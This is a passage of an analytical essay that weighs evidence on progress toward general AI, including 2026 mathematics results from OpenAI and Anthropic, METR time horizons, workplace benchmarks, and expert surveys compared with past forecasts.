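| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

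Seven of the ten abilities improved, which is evidence against purely narrow progress. But neither model could store new long-term memories. The total score depends on weighting every ability equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills such as movement and touch. The profile is also old for this field. They list only these two models on the project's website, so the profile does not show whether the models of 2026 have filled the gaps.

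Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the values and are therefore very sensitive to the lowest one. GPT-5's four scores for working memory were 100 percent for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combining different senses. Their ordinary average is 43.8 percent and the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9 percent, but the four separate scores are more informative than either average. The true geometric mean is zero, so the paper's result depends on the tiny number it substitutes for the 0. Substituting 1 percent would have given about 19 percent.

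Google DeepMind proposed its own list of ten mental faculties in March 2026. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for measuring systems on each faculty. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the tests the procedure requires.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers need to look for an underlying intelligence. They compared models' results on the first two versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The models that did better on ARC were not necessarily the ones people preferred. Results also varied across more practical tasks, such as extracting names from text.

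This counts against using ARC alone as a measure of general usefulness, but it is weaker evidence against a general ability. People may prefer an answer for its style, and companies' selective reporting has distorted LMArena's rankings, according to research that Kearns cites. Dhar and colleagues would measure generality directly, as a model's expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

generality = Σ P(task) × performance on that task

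They add that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other only on the easiest. Their approach requires no assumption about a hidden ability, but someone still has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets. A person who wants to use a model at work would naturally choose the tasks that make up that work.

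## Results on real research and work

Most of the tests described so far had answers that were already known. An open mathematical problem or a new fault in a company's software has no published answer for a model to memorise, and nobody designed either task to suit a machine. Success on such work is therefore stronger evidence of general capability than a prepared demonstration.

Selection can still make the evidence look better than it is. A company can choose the kinds of problems its model handles well, try thousands and announce only the successes, or count partial progress as a solution. An "open" problem may also have a forgotten answer. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and changed 111 from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of those had been solved years earlier. Mentat's *The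 redemption proof* recounts that OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that its model had solved ten problems from the list, but Bloom pointed out within days that it had only found solutions already in print. In May 2026, Bloom co-signed a paper verifying that an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a question Erdős asked in 1946.

### The mathematics of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its general-purpose model Astra. Willison (2026) noted in a link post that the company did not mention how many problems the model had failed to solve. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of about 2 percent.

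OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a much bigger result, a proof that a fluid flow that starts smoothly can later break down, with speeds growing without limit. Whether this can happen under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The company had set its newest internal model to work on every Millennium problem still open. Copies of the model worked as agents in groups, and the successful group had about 10,000 running at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

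OpenAI could also choose among the four versions of the problem in the official wording, and it gave different versions to different groups. The agents settled the two in which an outside force may act on the fluid. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The theorem is true regardless, though it may not be the one many mathematicians most wanted.

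On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. This time it disclosed how many problems it had attempted, about 4,000, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. Almost all the results came from one agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so coordination among thousands of agents cannot explain them. One exception was a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought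 such a result "complete science fiction".

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three out of 722 is a low rate, but the withdrawals show that the 372 results are not all independent successes. The model's answer to another famous question, whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, also relies on two other papers in the release.

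About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Lean's check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. The post gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers answers a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result in it. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and seems to have published some of the formal work before finishing it.

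*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. The result came from a rival of OpenAI, and mathematicians had singled out the problem long before either company existed, so this success comes close to the independent evidence that OpenAI's demonstrations of 2018 and 2019 lacked.

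### What the number attempted adds

A correct proof is still correct if many unreported failures came before it. Luck might explain a robot that succeeds once in fifty tries, but it doesn't explain a proof of a deep theorem. Unreported failures do affect estimates of how reliably a model solves problems and how much each solution costs.

By OpenAI's count, the model attempted 4,000 problems and made substantial progress on 372, or about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those attempted. If every attempt used the three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing that the average result took, the model used about 51 hours for each full solution (4,000 × 3 ÷ 234). That is still very little computing for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

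The success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A rate is more informative when someone outside the company chose the problems. First Proof is a set of ten research questions from mathematicians, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model answered six or seven of the second set in June. Even there, the model's operator can choose which answers to submit. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that for some problems in the first set it had used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts.

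djbinder's count, published on 2 December, avoids both kinds of selection to a large extent. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

| Problems | Who chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August release | OpenAI | 10 solved, number attempted not disclosed |
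| FrontierMath: Open Problems, as of August | Mathematicians | 3 of 50 solved |
| First Proof, second set, June | Mathematicians | 6 or 7 of 10 solved |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | About 234 of 4,000 solved, progress on 138 more |
| The 100 most-discussed open problems | Number of mentions in papers | 32 resolved in six months |

The August figure for FrontierMath comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, which added that the three solved problems were among the less interesting ones. The rows involve different models and levels of difficulty, so they do not form a trend. The last row also includes proofs by people with heavy help from AI. But its result is the hardest to attribute to a favourable choice of problems, because no company drew up the list and every unsolved problem on it counts against the total.

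Epoch AI has since set up a test that fixes the number of attempts beforehand. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom selected, all still unsolved in August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a set budget, and every failure is visible.

### How the model was trained

If OpenAI had trained the model almost entirely on mathematics, these results would be extraordinary but narrow task success. The company has published almost nothing that would show whether it did. It began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems "across most areas of mathematics", according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI later linked the start of such results to a particular level of pretraining loss. It has not said how much reinforcement learning on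 mathematics followed, and it published the prompts for only ten results.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) concluded that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or could be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain" without any generality. He is right to complain that the training details are missing. However, the August results narrow the possibilities because they came from a version of Astra, a general-purpose model that people soon used to write software, play unfamiliar games and move robot arms. Astra may have practised mathematics in training, but it was not built for a single purpose as OpenAI Five was.

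Breadth within mathematics is also some evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, appears in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had evidently learned the trick from the literature and applied it in two new places. Mathematicians would call that skill in a colleague, but it is still transfer within one subject.

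Contamination is also possible with open problems, because a model may have been trained on researchers' unpublished work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on a closely related fluid problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified user data helped to improve the model but cannot rule it out.

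### Time horizons

Fields outside mathematics have no list of famous open problems, so researchers need another way to measure difficulty. METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people from a few seconds to many hours. They paid experts to do the tasks and recorded the times. They then ran each model on every task and fitted a curve:

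P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.69, it gives 80 percent for tasks of 15 minutes and 20 percent for tasks of four hours.

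GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months over those six years, and the pace seemed faster with more recent models. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, and the test has too few tasks longer than a day to measure their horizons precisely.

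People often extend the line to predict when models will do a month's work. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. Some quick tasks defeat models, and some long ones are easy for them. The line also describes success half the time, which few employers would accept. Toby Ord pointed out that if a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, its success rate is

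S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so the length of task it completes 99 percent of the time is only about a seventieth of its horizon. For a horizon of 14.5 hours, that is 12 minutes.

The choice of tasks may matter more than either objection. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer grades most of them, and the people who set the human times had no background knowledge of them. When METR tried the same comparison on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. A 14.5-hour horizon for an outsider might therefore correspond to one to three hours for someone already in the job. METR also found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, although they were growing at a similar rate. The upward trend has been remarkably durable, but a one-month horizon on the chart would not mean that a model could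 do every kind of work that takes a person a month.

### AI research inside the laboratories

OpenAI reported how its agents performed on real research tasks from its staff in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

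By METR's definition, a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of about that length. That is well below the 14.5 hours METR measured for a weaker model eight months earlier, and close to the one to three hours suggested by the comparison with METR's own staff. The two organisations judge success differently, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. But it fits the view that tidy tests overstate how long models can work alone in a real organisation.

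The great advantage of these tasks is that nobody prepared them for show, but researchers choose which ones to give the agents. The success rate rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to avoid the agents' weak points, and it understates improvement if they give better agents harder work. OpenAI also made the estimate itself. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which at least suggests that the staff find the agents useful.

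*TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, measures the ability to decide what research is worth doing, separately from the ability to carry it out. A person or a model designs experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and draws conclusions from the results. The same coding agent runs every experiment, so programming skill cannot explain a difference in scores. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, so it could get equally far with about 43% as much.

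Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace held throughout, the leading models began the period roughly a quarter as efficient as the best expert. This is important evidence because sceptics often expected research taste to be the ability that stayed human longest. However, the problems all came from machine learning, where an experiment yields a number within hours or days and the model's developers have more expertise than in any other field.

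### Whether success depends on automatic checking

That limit leads to the most plausible narrow explanation for all these results, which is that models might have become superb at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and not much better at anything else. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can supply millions of rewards for such tasks. For example, it can check a proof with Lean or a program by running its tests.

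In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review as ways of judging software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38 percent of the time. Reviewers found that none of the passing code they examined was ready to use as it stood, because it lacked proper documentation, tests or tidy structure. In mathematics, OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in later releases, qualities that no program can check.

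Public tests have the same bias toward checkable work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the collection includes a problem only if a computer can verify its solution. This excludes most questions whose answer is a general proof, unless someone first states them in Lean. If most of a field's tests are like this, they will mostly show progress on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

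Other results are harder to explain by easy checking. Leech and colleagues found that only 21 percent of the October results were counterexamples, although models that relied on easy checking should do best at finding these, since one example is enough to disprove a claim. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. More than half of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code, and First Proof's questions required experts to read and judge the arguments.

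OpenAI's internal figures do not fully fit the pattern either. The agents did much worse on code that serves models than on monitoring training, even though engineers can check serving code fairly easily by running it and measuring its speed, while monitoring involves noticing that something looks wrong. Checkability seems to be one of several influences on performance, along with how much context a task requires and how many parts have to fit together.

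Professional work that can't be checked automatically provides a more direct test. For GDPval, published in September 2025, OpenAI asked experienced people in 44 occupations to set realistic assignments, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals, who didn't know who had written each response, judged the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in 48 percent of cases. By December the figure for GPT-5.2 was 71 percent. This suggests that models are also improving at work that can't be marked automatically, although developers can also train models on human ratings, and raters may reward polish.

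### Unclear goals, physical work and long projects

Each GDPval assignment came with a clear brief and the necessary files, which paying clients rarely provide. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In October 2025, within weeks of GDPval's launch, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept in 2.5 percent of them. Models have improved much since then and that figure is out of date, but it and GDPval's 48 percent came from models of the same generation. Success fell sharply when the job was longer, involved several kinds of file, and left more to the worker.

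Anthropic tested Claude on vaguer goals by letting it run a small shop in the company's office. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and letting staff talk it into discounts. Later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly made a profit, but people could still persuade them into bad deals. The improvement is evidence of wider ability, since nobody can automatically grade a month of shopkeeping until it ends, but part of it came from people improving the tools.

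AI remains well behind in physical work compared with mathematics, as Figure's 56 percent success rate in unfamiliar homes indicates. Models do better when machines that can carry out the physical steps already exist. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, studied the results and proposed the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making a protein had fallen by 40 percent. This shows that a model can do physical work through machines, but not that it can cope with a vague goal in such work, because the goal here was a single number that instruments could measure.

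Evidence on learning over months is the thinnest. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent nearly a year on their fluid problem with Claude and Codex as constant assistants, and the two people kept track of the project between sessions. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for theirs and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The agents' number and speed made up for their lack of lasting memory. Staff used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others, and partway through they replaced the model with a further trained version. The agents learned from one another's intermediate results, but only through text that somebody gave them. They would start the next problem with their notes, but without the better understanding of fluids that a mathematician would have gained from the same work.

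## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Researchers still have to rely partly on judgement to predict whether AI will learn over months or handle vague goals. Several organisations have surveyed experts, and enough predictions have reached their target dates to check how good expert judgement has been.

### A survey about methods

Sceptics of scaling most often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The whole survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20 percent were students, 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. The report's introduction gives no response rate, so readers can't tell whether people with strong views were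 more likely to reply.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, but only 36 percent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the response rate for the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on answers from roughly 170 to 260 people.

News reports changed the wording of AAAI's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76 percent of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would work, but AAAI's question covered every current approach. Fortune (2025) set the result beside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". LeCun was talking about scaling up language models with nothing added. "Current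 approaches" is broader, because models trained to reason by reinforcement learning were already on sale when AAAI published. Each respondent had to decide whether doing much more of that training would count as scaling or as a new method.

According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of respondents to an AAAI survey said that neural networks alone would not be enough. The survey had asked how large a share of symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit rules) human-level reasoning would need, and 61.8 percent said at least half. Someone who thinks a tenth is necessary would also reject neural networks "alone", while agreeing with most of what neural network developers are doing. It is unclear how such a person should count a language model that checks its proofs in Lean, since the network finds the proof but Lean is a symbolic program.

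### Surveys about dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" about the future of AI. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It gives no response rate, but 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both this wave and the first. LEAP uses "expert" broadly, and of the 277 experts listed in its *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

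The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year in which the panel would likely reach that agreement, assuming it did.

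The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and a median year of 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the panel sound more confident than it was. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the conditional chances gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). These products are approximate, since the same person did not necessarily give both medians.

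The wording of a survey question can move forecast dates by decades. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of the researchers contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap must come from how respondents reacted to the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys and adds that the people who answer may be unusually optimistic about AI.

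The AAAI and LEAP results are compatible because LEAP asked respondents for a date regardless of method, while the AAAI question about a method set no date. A researcher could expect AGI in 2050 from a method that has not been invented yet.

### How the surveys compare with events

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* survey, run in August and September 2025, set a lower bar by also counting problems that AI substantially helped to solve. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance of happening by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). OpenAI's agents produced their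 Navier–Stokes proof a year after that survey.

Earlier results suggested that forecasters were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected that by the end of the year some model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model succeeding at that rate on tasks that take 3 hours and 6 minutes.

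Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared many forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had also underestimated progress himself, predicting in August 2025 that AI would solve 32 percent of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. It had solved 94 percent by September. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which favours extreme ones. It also counts predictions that come true late as missed, whereas Todd judged that what company leaders promised within six months took six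 to 18 months.

Forecasters did better on other questions. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says there has been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year's tests of AI research were mostly accurate. The big underestimates therefore show that experts misjudged the pace of progress in mathematics and software. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, and faster progress than expected could by itself explain most of them.

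### Predictions by believers and sceptics

Well-known advocates and critics of scaling have also said things that events could contradict:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: systems that solve complex video games will, it hoped, be highly general | OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2 |
| OpenAI, 2019: building AGI will take billions of dollars | Spending has gone far beyond that, with the goal still in dispute |
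| Gwern, 2020: larger models will go on gaining more sophisticated abilities | They did, but much of the gain after 2023 came from post-training |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024: developers may already be at the limit of good training data | OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell until 2026, then fell quickly |
| François Chollet, 2024: OpenAI's o3 will score under 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 | Correct for o3, but a Google model reached 84.6 percent in February 2026 |
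| Gary Marcus, 2025: longer reasoning will help with maths and coding but probably not with open-ended work | Very large gains in maths, smaller but real ones in professional work |

The table omits OpenAI's most ambitious statements because nothing could have refuted them. Ilya Sutskever called near-term AGI "a serious possibility" without giving a date or a definition. The staff's bets were more specific. Half were on AGI arriving within 15 years of about 2019, so they remain open until the mid-2030s. In 2019, OpenAI replaced its hope for game-playing systems with a claim about the training method. It never withdrew the larger claim about near-term AGI, and in September 2026 it announced that AGI might have arrived. That is hard to reconcile with how little the economy has changed, given how OpenAI's own charter defines AGI.

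Gwern's prediction was bold for 2020, when many researchers expected the gains from size to run out. In 2022 he reported that the trend was holding. But he did not say which abilities would appear or when, and his theory allows for training on any tasks and data. Supporters and critics can therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning is part of scaling or something scaling lacked.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in *AI Scaling Myths* that there was "virtually no chance" of scaling alone leading to AGI. That prediction has not failed, but it has not been severely tested either, because companies soon stopped relying on scaling alone. They also saw strong commercial pressure towards smaller models. Outsiders can't check this because the leading companies keep model sizes secret. In December 2024, with Benedikt Ströbl, they wrote that it was premature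 to declare scaling dead. They expected longer reasoning to bring quick gains that would vary greatly between fields. This forecast was better than most, and it partly revised their earlier emphasis.

Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling has not worked", where scaling means adding ever more data and processors. He predicted "a major correction, possibly soon" in the AI industry, but gave no date or size, so no fall in share prices could prove him right or wrong. He also doubted that many companies would earn back their investments. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, though that figure does not show whether they made a profit. Marcus was more clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in the field,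 and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. In October 2026 Marcus partly revised his view, conceding that OpenAI's mathematical system could be a legitimate step toward AGI.

Chollet changed his assessment of the models in December 2024, when o3 solved most of his original puzzles. He accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He credited the new method and said that more computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to the same result. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quoted his harsher remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The remark dates from 2024, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the latest models. The claim also can't be tested, since nobody can observe how research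 would have gone without OpenAI.

### Pretraining alone and pretraining with additions

Much of this argument concerns two claims that people state in nearly the same words. One is that large enough pretraining will produce general intelligence on its own. The other is that it will do so when combined with reinforcement learning and tools such as memory, code and proof checkers. The first claim implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first, so a person could consistently give the first a 5 percent chance and the second 60 percent.

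Events since 2024 count against the first claim. Reasoning models far outscored models that answered immediately in hard mathematics and on ARC, and OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss barely changed. This does not prove that an enormously larger pretrained model would fail, but companies found and adopted a cheaper way to improve their models.

The same events support the second claim, because the additions worked and the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 combined them. Marcus was therefore largely right that pure scaling would not be enough, but too pessimistic about what could be added to it. The transfer experiments suggest that pretraining may still account for much of these systems' success.

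Some forecasters think current pretraining may already be enough for one very important purpose, building a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into one. Sutskever and Richard Sutton dispute both claims, Sutton because such models do not keep learning from experience. A model that learned a job over several months as a new employee does, using only text notes and further post-training, would be strong evidence against their view.

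### Current forecasts

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, Digg reported. He defines this as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. The Free Press Journal reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

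| Forecast | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | People try hard to find an ordinary cognitive task at which it falls short, and cannot |
| Hassabis: AGI | By about 2028 or 2029 | A system that knows only what people knew in 1911 derives general relativity |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
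| LEAP's median expert: AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that a system meets the definition |
| Marcus: no AI able to do eight of ten listed tasks | Through 2027 | Judges assess the tasks |

The test Legg described to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 resembles Chollet's criterion for the arrival of AGI. Hassabis's test is far more demanding, since almost no human could pass it. Legg could be right about 2027 and LEAP's experts about 2050, because a machine can match a typical person years before it outperforms the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and other desk workers.

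Marcus's forecast is a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI already often converts proofs this way, so the outcome will depend on the other tasks. A major strength of the forecast is that it can be proved wrong on a known date.

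Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) show in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* how fast such forecasts can change. The most optimistic of these AI Futures Project forecasters had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. In November, all the forecasters came to expect one in 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The estimate behind this large shift was uncertain, with METR giving a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

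The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI, although Benaich grades his own predictions every year. He judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, he will have to decide what he meant by AGI after seeing what happened.

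### What agreement among experts adds

When hundreds of experts agree, it is tempting to treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. But they have read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 475 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, this comes to about three. Adding thousands more would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

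Experts also influence one another's forecasts. In *Wave 2*, LEAP panellists who thought AI likely to solve a Millennium Prize Problem drew on a statement by Hassabis, so their forecasts can't serve as independent support for his. Legg's view is unusual in this respect, since he wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028 and so can't have based that forecast on later demonstrations such as GPT-2 or a robot hand.

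Expert opinion adds most where the experts know something the public doesn't. Staff at the leading companies use models months before release, which may be why their leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than superforecasters'. They also have money and reputations at stake. One period of rapid progress can't show whether they had better information or were lucky optimists, since either would have produced equally accurate forecasts.

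LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which at least makes it possible to see which events change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Both rounds came before the mathematical results of August to November 2026, which most of them had not expected to see for many years.
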